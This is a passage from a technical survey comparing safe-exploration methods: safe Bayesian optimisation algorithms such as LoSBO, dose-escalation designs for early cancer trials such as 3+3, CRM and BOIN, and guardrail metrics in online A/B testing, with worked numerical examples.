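These functions were artificial and rather bumpy, and the confidence bands seemed to do worse on them than on functions the team generated another way. Nobody knows how often a real machine or patient behaves like the worst of them.

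### Why nobody can tune β by trial

Fiedler and colleagues point out that a hard safety requirement applies from the first trial, which rules out tuning β by trial and error. Engineers would usually start with β = 2 and raise it if something broke, but here a failure could damage the robot or harm the patient. Any safety violations during tuning also count towards the total.

Practice runs without a violation are weak evidence that β is large enough. On the worst function above, three runs in a row would avoid a violation 36% of the time. A β that worked on one robot may also be too small for another whose outcome function has a larger norm.

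A fixed β can still be useful, and several teams have used one on real robots with good results. Fiedler and colleagues suggest calling such learners cautious, which seems about right, because they avoid most bad trials but nobody can say in advance how often they will fail to. That is acceptable when a bad trial does no lasting damage, as with a robot that can fall over and get up again.

### LoSBO: certifying actions without the norm

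Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies an action x after measuring y at a tried action x′ if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L the Lipschitz bound, d the distance between the actions and h the threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true outcome at x′ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to x.

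In the running example, L = 1, the threshold is 0, and the trial at x = 2 returned 2.31. If measurement errors never exceed 0.5, the true outcome at 2 is at least 1.81, so LoSBO certifies everything from 0.2 to 3.8, whereas SafeOpt certified 0.5 to 3.5.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to decide which certified action to try. A bad kernel or a small β can now waste trials but can't cause a violation, so engineers can adjust both during the run. The guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct.

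On the 100 test functions, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, almost every run was able to start, and final performance was 91%, better than any row in the table. The lack of violations was expected because the team calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows that LoSBO explores well with a correct bound, but doesn't test it with a wrong one. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable action, and the team suspects that it would fail to explore properly in some unusual cases.

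If L is set too low, LoSBO can certify unsafe points. Suppose the outcome in the running example can change by 2 per unit. It could then fall from 1.81 to 0 by x = 2.9, but LoSBO would still certify x = 3.8. Estimating L from data is circular, because the learner would need measurements from steep and possibly dangerous places before it could certify them.

Near the edge of the safe set, noise alone can push the measurement of a safe action below the threshold, and somebody may hit the emergency stop. Setting the noise bound E to twice the largest measurement error prevents these false alarms but makes the safe set smaller.

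LoSBO can work without the finite list of actions that SafeOpt uses. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the actions already tried, so ordinary optimisation software can search inside each ball. This variant has been tested on artificial functions with up to ten parameters.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) reported the first real-world test. It extended LoSBO to several safety constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed track, at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance, to prevent the controller from making it swing from side to side. Tuning one parameter in 15 trials improved the score by 70%, and then tuning three parameters in 13 trials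 improved it by another 28%. The car broke neither constraint in either round of tuning.

The Lipschitz bounds were educated estimates from expert judgement and simulation. For the turning constraint, the team used 3 in the simulation study and 1.5 on the car. Faults in the communication protocol also gave the learner some false measurements. A false measurement can be wrong by more than E, which the guarantee doesn't cover, though Menn and colleagues take the safe outcome as a sign that the method is robust. In the simulations, the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt had no violations either. The car test shows that engineers can find workable bounds for a system they know well, but not that LoSBO is safer there than SafeOpt.

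### Estimating the norm from data

Lipschitz bounds are easier to understand than norms, but they are also unknown. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) still use the norm but try to estimate it as the trials come in.

After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, allowing for noise. Each function is a sum of kernel bumps, so the algorithm can calculate its norm exactly. It then sorts the norms and uses one near the top as its upper limit for the true function's norm. At the paper's settings, it may discard roughly the 75 largest. A neural network provides a separate estimate that keeps the limit from going too low.

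In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the 10% it allows. It also stayed safe and improved the score on all six simulated tasks used to compare it with SafeOpt, including a lunar lander in unexpected wind. SafeOpt often crashed the lander when its guess for the norm was low, and usually explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high. All 30 trials of the method on a real Furuta pendulum were safe.

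The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. The norm estimate has a 90% chance of being high enough, and if it is, the band has a 99% chance of holding, so the guaranteed chance of a safe run is only about 89%. That figure itself has a 1% chance of being wrong, because the 1,000 random functions might be unrepresentative.

It also depends on the new assumption that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues accept that nobody can verify this, since there is only one true function and we don't know how it was chosen. The 200 test functions were also random sums of bumps, so the test was unlikely to show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

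Real machines may differ most from the random functions when they are near the edge of safety. If a system multiplies its error by a at every time step, then after 100,000 steps the error has practically vanished with a = 0.9999 but has grown 22,000-fold with a = 1.0001. A function that changes this much between two nearly identical settings has a very large norm and a very large Lipschitz constant. Tokmak and colleagues use this example to argue for estimating the norm separately in small regions around the tried actions, so that abrupt changes in unsafe areas don't hold back exploration in safe ones. This does speed up learning. But a learner extends its safe set by moving beyond the region it has measured, and the measurements may give little warning if the function turns steep just outside that region.

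### When the noise model is wrong

Using R in the formula for β assumes that extreme noise values are rare. Radar sensors and network delays can violate this assumption. On real systems, the amount of noise also often depends on the action. A robot arm's readings may be steady under a gentle controller but erratic under an aggressive one. If R is too small for the actual noise, the band is too narrow.

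*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces R with bounds computed from simulated noise. Before each trial, the algorithm draws a batch of errors from a model of the noise and takes the largest as a bound. The bounds for all trials so far then replace the noise term in β. With one measured quantity and the paper's settings, the algorithm needs 71 simulated errors for the first trial and 158 for the hundredth, which take almost no time to generate.

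With extreme, action-dependent noise on an artificial function, this method stayed safe, while standard SafeOpt bounds led to violations. The comparison favoured this method because the scale of the noise was a fifth of the action's value (0.02 at an action of 0.1), but the standard bounds used an R of 0.00001. A more realistic R would have made the standard method more cautious. The paper's two other tests used milder noise. With small uniform errors on an artificial function, the method did about as well as the standard bounds, and with normal noise on a simulated robot arm, all 200 trials were safe.

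The theorem gives a 90% chance that the entire run is safe, but each measurement error has up to a 10% chance of exceeding its simulated bound. Over 100 trials, several errors could exceed their bounds. This may do no harm, because β depends on the combined size of all the bounds and most errors are far smaller than their bounds, but the proof doesn't show this.

The method also needs a noise model accurate enough to simulate from, and still needs the RKHS norm. It corrects the smaller of the two terms in β.

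### Simulating the whole function

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use the norm. Instead, the user describes what kinds of function are plausible, in a form a computer can sample from. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements. At each action, the lowest value among these functions becomes the lower end of the band and the highest becomes the upper end. An action is in the safe set if all the generated functions are above the threshold at that action.

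The functions can have sudden jumps, which most kernels and all Lipschitz bounds rule out, but this approach takes more computing time. In one example with 1,000 possible actions, the standard theory required 21,338 simulated functions. Only 41 of them touched the edge of the band, and a refined method that accounts for this needed 674 in its final batch.

Tokmak and colleagues tuned two settings of a Furuta pendulum in 20 trials. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. The pendulum stayed within both limits in every trial and swayed much less by the end.

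However, the theorem covers one trial at a time. At the paper's settings, it allows each trial a 10% chance of being unsafe. If those risks were independent, the chance of 20 safe trials would be only 12%, so the pendulum did far better than the theorem guarantees. To keep the total risk over 20 trials to 5%, the user would have to allow only 0.25% per trial, which requires many more simulated functions and widens the band.

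The assumption about the true function is also stronger than in the norm-estimation method, because the function itself must come from the right distribution, not only its norm. A user who has seen a hundred similar machines may be able to describe that distribution fairly well, but for a new drug or a new type of robot, the description is largely a guess. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong guess to future work.

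### Accepting violations and correcting for them

All these methods try to get the confidence band right before the optimiser relies on it, whereas online conformal methods start with a band that may be wrong and correct it when violations occur. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang et al., 2023) brings this idea to safe Bayesian optimisation and caps the share of unsafe trials without assuming anything about the safety function's norm.

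A simple version keeps a running tally. If the cap is 5%, each violation raises the tally by 0.95 and each safe trial lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe trials to offset one violation. A higher tally widens the band and shrinks the safe set. If the tally reaches a ceiling, the learner may use only its safe starting point until the tally comes down.

The cap on the violation rate holds even if the kernel is badly wrong. After T trials with V violations, the tally has changed by V − 0.05T. It can't rise much above the ceiling, because the learner commits no violations while it stays at the starting point. So V − 0.05T never exceeds some constant C, and the violation rate V/T is at most 0.05 + C/T. A bad model makes the learner spend more time at the starting point, where it learns very little.

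The method suits errors that do little harm and are easy to see. An online shop that tests 10,000 page layouts can tolerate 500 that load too slowly, because customers who get a slow page can reload it. If C is 3, the guaranteed limit is 5.03%.

It works badly when a single violation is a disaster. Only violations reveal that the band is too narrow, and if the first one destroys the machine, there are no later trials in which to correct the violation rate. The tally also adds the same 0.95 for a mild breach as for a death. And the band narrows again as safe trials accumulate, so a long safe period leads to riskier actions.

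The guarantee is also less useful when there are few trials. With 20 trials and C = 3, the limit is 20%, or four violations. A designer can aim below the cap to make up for the extra term, but only if the cap is high enough. In a trial with 30 patients, a cap of 1% permits 0.3 violations. One seriously injured patient would put the trial over the cap, and it would take another 70 patients without a violation to bring the rate back down to 1%.

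## How does an early clinical trial choose the next dose?

Researchers running an early cancer trial usually look for a dose at which 20% to 35% of patients suffer a severe side effect, which is far more harm than most users of safe Bayesian optimisation would accept. They have to find that dose with a few dozen patients.

Phase I trials are a drug's first tests in people. For most diseases the participants are healthy volunteers, and the investigators try to avoid serious side effects altogether. Many cancer drugs are too harmful to give to healthy volunteers, so the participants are patients, who have often run out of other treatments. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes the usual assumption for drugs that kill cells directly, which is that a higher dose does more damage to both the tumour and the patient. If that's true,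 the best dose is the highest one patients can tolerate.

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough, by a definition fixed in advance, to count against raising the dose. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, give the usual cut-off as grade 3 or higher on a scale where grade 1 is mild and grade 5 is death. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT probability is closest to a chosen target, such as 30%. That probability can be above the target. For example, if two neighbouring doses have true DLT rates of 20% and 35%, the MTD for a 30% target is the dose with the 35% rate.

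A DLT is therefore not a violation in itself. If 30 patients take a dose with a DLT rate of 30%, about nine of them will have one, and the dose is still within the limit.

SafeOpt would require strong evidence that a dose is safe before anyone takes it, which is impractical in a trial. Even for a dose already in use, doctors would need nine patients in a row without a DLT to be 95% confident that the DLT rate is below 30%. At a rate of 30%, the chance of seeing no DLTs is 5.8% in eight patients (0.7⁸) and 4.0% in nine (0.7⁹). If the true rate were only 10%, there would still be just a 39% chance of seeing no DLTs in nine patients. Doctors using dose-escalation rules therefore have to choose the next dose on much weaker evidence, often from three patients.

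### The first dose

The starting dose is the trial's safe starting point, but investigators have to infer it from other species or from cells in a dish.

One method for choosing the first dose begins with the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which animals show no harm. Suppose this is 50 mg per kg of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. Small animals tolerate more per kilogram, so the standard conversion divides the rat figure by 6.2 and the dog figure by 1.8, which gives 8.1 and 5.6 mg per kg for a human. The investigators take the lower figure and usually divide it by a safety factor of 10. For a person weighing 60 kg, the first dose would be about 33 mg.

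Cancer trials often start higher, for instance at a tenth of the dose that severely harms 10% of rodents. Starting very low would give more patients doses too weak to help them.

Animal tests can be a poor guide to drugs that act on a specifically human target, such as an antibody that activates immune cells. For these drugs, investigators estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level, which is the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a person. This approach spread after six volunteers fell critically ill in the TGN1412 trial of 2006. The calculation may use the fraction of target receptors that the drug occupies, c/(c + K), where c is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half of them. Filling 10% of the receptors takes a concentration of K/9, and filling 90% takes 9K, which is 81 times as much. If investigators can also calculate a dose from animal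 studies, the cautious choice is the lower of the two.

Early trials often use sentinel dosing, in which the first participant at a new dose takes it alone while the others wait a day or more. If the drug causes a violent reaction in everyone within an hour, one person is injured instead of six. But a reaction that affects 30% of people has a 70% chance of not occurring in the first participant, and waiting a day won't reveal harm that takes a week to appear.

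### The 3+3 rule

Most cancer trials then follow a simple rule. Three patients take the dose, and the doctors wait for the observation window to end. If nobody has a DLT, the next three patients get the next dose up. If two or three have one, escalation stops. If exactly one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a DLT. When escalation stops, the trial recommends the dose below, often after testing it in a total of six patients.

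For a dose with true DLT probability p, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance of no DLTs in the first three patients. The second is the chance of exactly one DLT in those three and none in the next three.

| True DLT rate | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule has about a one-in-six chance of moving past a dose that harms half the patients. Over a whole trial, though, it recommends too low a dose more often than too high a one. Suppose five doses have true rates of harm of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and the target is 30%. To recommend the fourth dose, the trial has to get past the first three (63%), then past the fourth itself (49%), and then stop at the fifth (77%). Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of recommending the dose that matches the target. In the simplest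 version, without the extra check, the trial recommends a dose that is too low 66% of the time and one that is too high 7% of the time. In the remaining 3%, it stops at the first dose and recommends nothing.

The rule also has no target DLT rate, so a team that wants 20% would make the same decisions as a team that wants 30%. It uses only the results at the current dose, so five cohorts without a DLT at lower doses have no effect on the decision when the sixth cohort has two.

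### Fitting a curve: the continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, assumes that the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) varies with dose along a curve of a known shape. After each cohort, it re-estimates the curve from all the data so far and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

*A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a common version of the model with one adjustable number. Before the trial, doctors guess a DLT rate for each dose, and the model raises all the guesses to the same power. With a power of 0.5, guesses of 10% and 20% become 32% and 45%. With a power of 2, they become 1% and 4%. Because the power is the only number to estimate, a result at any dose shifts the whole curve.

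A simplified version with five possible curves shows the steps. Each row of the table is a curve with the MTD at a different dose, and all five curves are equally likely at the start. The first six patients, three at dose 1 and three at dose 2, have no DLTs. Then two of the three patients at dose 3 have DLTs.

| If the MTD is | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Probability after six patients | Probability after nine |
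|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 5 | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 12% |
| Dose 4 | 8% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 29% | 23% |
| Dose 3 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 19% | 29% |
| Dose 2 | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 10% | 26% |
| Dose 1 | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 3% | 11% |

After six patients, the average of the rows, weighted by their probabilities, gives an estimated DLT risk of 23% at dose 3 and 33% at dose 4. Dose 4 is closer to the 30% target, so the method would choose it next. Trials usually forbid skipping an untried dose, so the next three patients get dose 3, and two of them have a DLT. That result has a 4% chance under the first row and a 33% chance under the fourth, so probability shifts toward the lower rows of the table. The new estimates are 22% for dose 2, 33% for dose 3 and 45% for dose 4. Dose 3 is now the closest to 30%, so the next patients also get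 it, despite the two DLTs.

This can go badly wrong if the doctors are too confident beforehand. Suppose they had been sure that doses 1 and 2 were below the MTD and had left out the last two rows. After the same nine patients, the estimates would be 23% for dose 3 and 35% for dose 4. Dose 4 would be closer to the target, so the method would raise the dose just after two of three patients had DLTs. Investigators can add a rule against that step, but the curve would still be wrong.

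### Overdose control

The method treats a dose whose rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is 5 percentage points above the target as no worse than one 5 points below it. Escalation with overdose control adds the safety constraint that no patient gets a dose with more than a 25% probability of being an overdose, defined here as a dose with a DLT rate above 35%.

In the example, dose 3 is an overdose if either of the last two rows is right. After nine patients, those rows have a combined probability of 37%, so dose 3 is ruled out. Dose 2 is an overdose only if the last row is right, which has a probability of 11%, so the next patients get dose 2.

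However, the constraint depends on the same curves. If the last two rows were missing, it would still block dose 4, but it would allow dose 3, because none of the remaining rows puts dose 3 above 30%. The model would treat an unsafe dose as certainly safe, which can also happen in SafeOpt when the kernel is wrong.

The Bayesian logistic regression model, an existing design that Liao and colleagues describe, pairs the 25% rule with a more flexible curve:

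log(p/(1 − p)) = log α + β log(d/d*)

Here d is the dose, d* is a reference dose, α is the odds of a DLT at the reference dose and β is how steeply the odds rise with dose. If the reference dose has a DLT rate of 30% and β is 1, half that dose has a rate of about 18%. The design starts with wide uncertainty about α and β and updates its estimates after each cohort.

### BOIN: two boundaries worked out in advance

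The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) does not need a dose-toxicity curve during the trial. After each cohort, the team divides the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients who have taken it and compares the result with two boundaries. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard settings. For a target DLT rate φ, a rate of φ₁ = 0.6φ counts as too low and a rate of φ₂ = 1.4φ as too high. With a target of 30%, these are 18% and 42%.

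The lower boundary is the observed rate that fits 18% and 30% equally well. If y of n patients have DLTs, that happens when

0.18ʸ × 0.82ⁿ⁻ʸ = 0.30ʸ × 0.70ⁿ⁻ʸ

Taking logarithms and solving for y/n gives

y/n = log(0.82/0.70) / log((0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)) = 0.236

The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives the upper boundary:

y/n = log(0.70/0.58) / log((0.42 × 0.70)/(0.30 × 0.58)) = 0.359

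The number of patients cancels out of the formulas for the two boundaries, so the same values work for a cohort of any size. The trial moves up one dose if the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is at or below 0.236, moves down if it is above 0.359, and otherwise stays at the same dose.

In the same first nine patients, doses 1 and 2 each have 0 DLTs in 3, so the trial moves up twice. Dose 3 has 2 in 3, or 67%, so the trial moves back down. Three more patients take dose 2 and one has a DLT. Dose 2 now has 1 in 6, or 17%, so the trial returns to dose 3. None of the next three patients has a DLT, which brings dose 3 to 2 in 6, or 33%, and the trial stays there. One of the following three has a DLT, so the rate remains 33%, at 3 in 9. If the trial ended here, after 18 patients, it would choose dose 3, whose observed rate is the closest to 30%. The 3+3 rule would have stopped after the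 first nine patients, without trying dose 3 again.

If the observed DLT rates at the end of the trial fall as the dose rises, BOIN smooths them. For example, 2 DLTs in 6 patients at one dose and 1 in 6 at the next become a rate of 25% at both.

A separate rule removes a dose, and all higher ones, once the probability that its DLT rate exceeds the target passes 95%. The calculation initially treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and requires at least three patients. Three DLTs in three patients give a probability of 99%, so the rule removes the dose. Two in three give 92%, so the dose stays available. This is why the trial in the example could go back to dose 3.

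### How the designs compare

Nobody can run the same trial on the same patients under several designs, so the comparisons come from simulation. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, simulated nine scenarios with five doses and up to 30 patients, 5,000 times each. When the 3+3 rule stopped early, the remaining patients got the dose it had chosen. The results for a 30% target were:

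| Design | Trials that chose the MTD | Patients treated above the MTD | Patients treated at the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 35% | Fewest | Fewest |
| Continual reassessment | 60% | 15 points more than 3+3 | 4 points more |
| BOIN | 61% | 11 points more than 3+3 | 5 points more |

By subtraction, the share of patients treated below the MTD was roughly 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the two newer designs. In a trial of 30 patients, they would overdose three to five more people and underdose about five or six fewer. Park and colleagues argue that the 3+3 rule is too conservative, because a wrong choice in phase I means wrong doses for the much larger group in phase II. The argument is fair, but the phase I patients receive the extra overdoses, while most of the benefit goes to later patients. Two of the paper's authors, Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan, also devised BOIN.

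The simulations also tested cohorts that differed from their planned size, for instance because a patient dropped out. Only 10 of the 45 real trials that Park and colleagues examined kept to their planned cohort sizes throughout. The 3+3 rule doesn't cover a result such as one DLT in four patients, whereas BOIN compares the observed rate of 0.25 with its boundaries as usual. On average, irregular cohorts reduced the accuracy of both newer designs by less than one percentage point.

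Liao and colleagues compared seven designs, including one of their own, in 15 scenarios with 10,000 simulated trials each. The 3+3 rule again generally chose the right dose less often than the newer designs. Continual reassessment was the least likely to choose too low a dose in most scenarios, but it could choose a toxic one.

The Bayesian logistic regression model, which applies the 25% overdose rule, also had a low rate of correct choices, especially when the lowest dose was the MTD. Escalation tended to stop early, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the strict rule was the reason. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose all 30 patients in a trial take the same dose and 9 have DLTs, which is exactly the 30% target. Judged on that dose alone, with every rate equally likely beforehand, there is still a 31% probability that its true rate is above 35%, so the rule would reject the dose.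 In practice the fitted curve also uses results from other doses, but there are no results from below the lowest dose.

Liao and colleagues describe a real antibody trial in which three designs would lead to different doses. The aim was to find the highest dose with a DLT rate below 33%. One of five patients had a DLT at dose 5, and two of six at dose 6. The 3+3 rule would then select dose 5, BOIN would assign more patients to dose 6, and the curve-based design with overdose control would select a dose in between. With two DLTs in six patients, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate at dose 6 runs from about 4% to 78%, which is too wide to support Liao and colleagues' description of that dose as too toxic.

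### What trials actually use

The 3+3 rule is still the usual choice. Li and colleagues reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022, and 74% used it. An earlier review found 88% for 2014 to 2019. Model-based designs rose to about 10%, from 1.6% of trials between 1991 and 2006. The drop from 88% to 74% may partly reflect how the reviewers found their trials, since Li and colleagues relied on one database search and excluded 72 papers they couldn't access.

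Of the dose escalations in the review, 48% never reached an MTD. Some of these drugs were probably not very toxic at any dose the investigators planned to give. The choice of rule matters less in trials of such drugs, because every design raises the dose when patients have no DLTs. When a trial doesn't find an MTD, the highest dose tested is often used in its place.

Shortages of time, money and statisticians hold back newer designs, as does a lack of published examples, according to Li and colleagues. Many doctors also see the curve-fitting designs as a black box. Their worry is understandable, because these designs can recommend a higher dose after two DLTs in three patients. BOIN largely avoids the black-box problem because a doctor can check each decision with a calculator. Regulators are a lesser obstacle. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration designated BOIN fit for purpose in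 dose finding, although no trial has to use it.

### Bandits with a limit on harm

Machine learning researchers treat dose finding as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy result each time. Aziz and colleagues describe continual reassessment as a greedy strategy for this problem because it always picks the dose that currently looks best.

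One proposal is Thompson sampling, which picks each dose at random with a probability equal to its chance of being the MTD. The randomness makes the learner explore. In the five-curve example, though, dose 5 has a 38% chance of being the MTD after six patients. The seventh patient would therefore have a 38% chance of getting dose 5, even though nobody has yet taken more than dose 2.

To address this problem, Aziz and colleagues restrict the choice to an admissible set. A dose qualifies only if someone has already taken it or it is the next one up. In the example, the choice is now between doses 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. A dose must also have no more than an 80% probability of being more toxic than the MTD. This limit is loose compared with the 25% used in overdose control, but Aziz and colleagues report that their method performed better when the limit was not too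 small. In their simulations, variants of Thompson sampling typically did better than established designs. They also prove that the simplest variant rarely chooses a dose other than the MTD in the long run, but they acknowledge that the resulting bound on the error probability is not very informative unless the number of patients is very large.

Most bandit work on dose finding does not penalise trying an unsafe dose, as Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) point out in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*. One exception is SEEDA, an algorithm from *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It is designed to help as many patients as possible while keeping the average rate of dose-limiting toxicity over the whole trial below a limit with high probability. It estimates a one-parameter toxicity curve, excludes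 doses that appear too toxic, then picks the remaining dose whose benefit could plausibly be the highest.

A limit on the average DLT rate allows a lot of harm to individuals. SEEDA begins by giving every dose once, including the highest, which escalation is meant to prevent. In the main simulation, with 900 patients and a limit of 35%, it gave 17% of them, about 155 people, doses with true DLT rates of 45% or 60%. The average DLT rate was still about 20%, because most of the others took mild doses.

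Shen and colleagues report that the 3+3 rule did worse, giving 23% of patients those two doses and recommending the 60% dose in 23% of trials. Under the formula above, the ordinary 3+3 rule would recommend that dose about 1% of the time. The simulation probably applied the same final selection rule to every design, which would explain the difference and make the 23% figure weak evidence about the 3+3 rule's own recommendations.

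*SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar limit to pairs of drugs, but enforces it patient by patient. Its algorithm picks the combination most likely to be the maximum tolerated dose, provided the combination's estimated risk fits within a running budget. With a target toxicity rate of 30% and a 5-point margin, each patient adds 0.35 dose-limiting toxicities to the budget, and each dose given subtracts a cautious estimate of its risk.

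In simulated trials of 60 patients, the budget kept the share of trials that broke the limit within the permitted 5% on all four artificial datasets. Without it, the share was 41% to 46% on three of them. But unused budget can build up. If the first 20 patients took mild doses with a total estimated risk of 4 DLTs, the budget for the next patient is 21 × 0.35 − 4 = 3.35. Each patient counts for at most one DLT, so the budget no longer rules out any dose. The patient's protection then depends on the algorithm's estimate of the MTD.

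Averages can also hide harm to one group. Lee and colleagues simulated trials with two groups of patients, one of which tolerated the drugs much less well. When the algorithm treated everyone as one population, only 0.4% of trials broke the limit overall, but 73% broke it for the more sensitive group. When the algorithm modelled the groups separately and recruited them equally, the figure for the more sensitive group fell to 3%.

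### What it helps to know that toxicity rises with dose

Nearly all these designs assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. This gives the trial a natural starting point and an order in which to try the doses. A result at one dose is also evidence about the others. If dose 3 is too toxic, BOIN can remove doses 4 and 5 without giving them to anyone.

If toxicity always rises with dose, the safe doses form a single block at the bottom of the range. The trial can then reach all of them by going up one dose at a time, which avoids SafeOpt's difficulty with gaps between safe regions. There may still be no reason to reach the highest safe dose, because with some newer cancer drugs the benefit stops increasing well below the MTD. A trial that counts only DLTs won't detect this.

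The assumption doesn't limit how much worse the next dose can be. In the antibody trial, a fitted curve put the risk of toxicity at 36% for dose 6 and 85% for dose 7. To guarantee that a learner tries only safe doses with high probability, Wang and colleagues must also assume a Lipschitz bound on toxicity, a known safety threshold and a known safe starting dose for each drug. Even then, the version for general curves may slightly exceed the threshold. SafeOpt has the same requirements, and a first-in-human trial can rarely supply the Lipschitz bound.

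With two drugs, even the order of toxicity is partly unknown. Raising both doses makes a combination more toxic, but raising one and lowering the other could make it more or less toxic. In *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, Barnett, George and colleagues (2024) study trials of two drugs at three doses each, which makes nine combinations and 36 pairs to compare. For nine of those pairs, nobody knows in advance which combination is more toxic. With four doses of each drug, the same is true of 36 pairs out of 120.

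A bad result therefore rules out less. If the middle combination is too toxic, investigators can drop it and the three others with at least as much of both drugs. But the result doesn't establish whether a high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other is too toxic. In one of Barnett and colleagues' scenarios, the middle combination has a DLT rate of 30%. Raising drug A one step and lowering drug B one step increases the rate to 45%, while doing the reverse reduces it to 15%.

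All five designs in the main comparison forbid raising the doses of both drugs at once. Three of them, including the two-drug version of BOIN, change only one drug's dose at a time. The other two also allow raising one dose while lowering the other, which explores the grid faster but may expose patients to more toxicity than the team expects. Barnett and colleagues conclude that these designs find the MTD about as often as curve-based designs and are safer in several scenarios.

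The 36 simulated patients had to cover nine combinations, or four patients each if spread evenly, which makes it hard to set the rule for abandoning a toxic combination. Barnett and colleagues wanted trials to recommend nothing at least 85% of the time when every combination was too toxic, with DLT rates of 45% to 65%. To achieve this with BOIN, they used a cut-off of 84% instead of the standard 95%. At 84%, two DLTs among the first three patients are enough to end the whole trial. This will happen 43% of the time if the lowest combination has a true DLT rate of 45%, but also 22% of the time if its true rate is exactly 30%, which would make it the right combination to recommend.

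## How do online platforms limit the harm a new feature can do?

A large website can compare its old and new software on millions of users, whereas an early drug trial has to judge each dose on a handful of patients. The website needs such a large sample because most harmful changes make things only slightly worse for each user. If a feature raises the share of users whose app crashes from 1% to 1.1%, the rise is hard to tell from an ordinary bad week, but releasing the feature to 100 million people would cause crashes for another 100,000 of them.

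Companies run A/B tests to separate a feature's effect from ordinary variation. Software randomly assigns each user to a control group, which keeps the existing version, or a treatment group, which gets the new feature. Both groups go through the same weekends, holidays and network failures, so a difference between them comes either from the feature or from chance. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. By convention, the difference is significant if that probability is below 5%.

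*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft uses these tests. Each team has success metrics, such as how much people use the product, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the success metrics. Typical guardrails are how often the app crashes, how often it freezes and its loading time.

Microsoft also checks whether the results contain the expected share of users from each group. Suppose 100,000 users should split evenly, but the results contain 50,000 from the control group and 48,000 from the treatment group. The new version may be crashing before it can send any data, in which case the results leave out the users it harmed most.

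### Finding no harm is not the same as ruling it out

A test can fail to find harm because there is none, or because it had too few users to detect it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify, the music-streaming company, accounts for this. A deterioration test assumes that the feature does no harm and looks for evidence that it does, while a non-inferiority test assumes that the feature does harm by at least a margin fixed in advance and looks for evidence that any harm is smaller.

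For example, suppose a company is willing to lose up to 1% of listening time. Here are four possible results:

| Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Significant harm? | Harm above 1% ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | −3.0% to +2.0% | No | No |
| −0.1% | −0.6% to +0.4% | No | Yes |
| −0.4% | −0.7% to −0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| −2.0% | −2.8% to −1.2% | Yes | No |

People often report the first result as "no significant harm", although the feature may be reducing total listening by 3%. In the third result, the feature almost certainly does some harm, but less than the margin.

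Let δ be the true change, where positive values mean improvement, and let m be the margin. A feature passes the non-inferiority test if the test rejects δ ≤ −m, which in practice means that the lower end of the confidence interval for δ lies above −m. SafeOpt applies much the same rule to its lower bounds, but it requires this evidence before an action is tried, whereas a company gets the evidence by exposing users to the feature.

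The choice of margin has to be a judgement, because it can't be calculated. A platform needs a very large test if it sets a small margin, but risks real damage if it sets a large one. The margin also applies to one release at a time, so ten releases that each reduce listening by just under 1% would together reduce it by almost 10%.

### How many users it takes to see the harm

A standard approximation gives the number of users each group needs:

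n = 16σ²/Δ²

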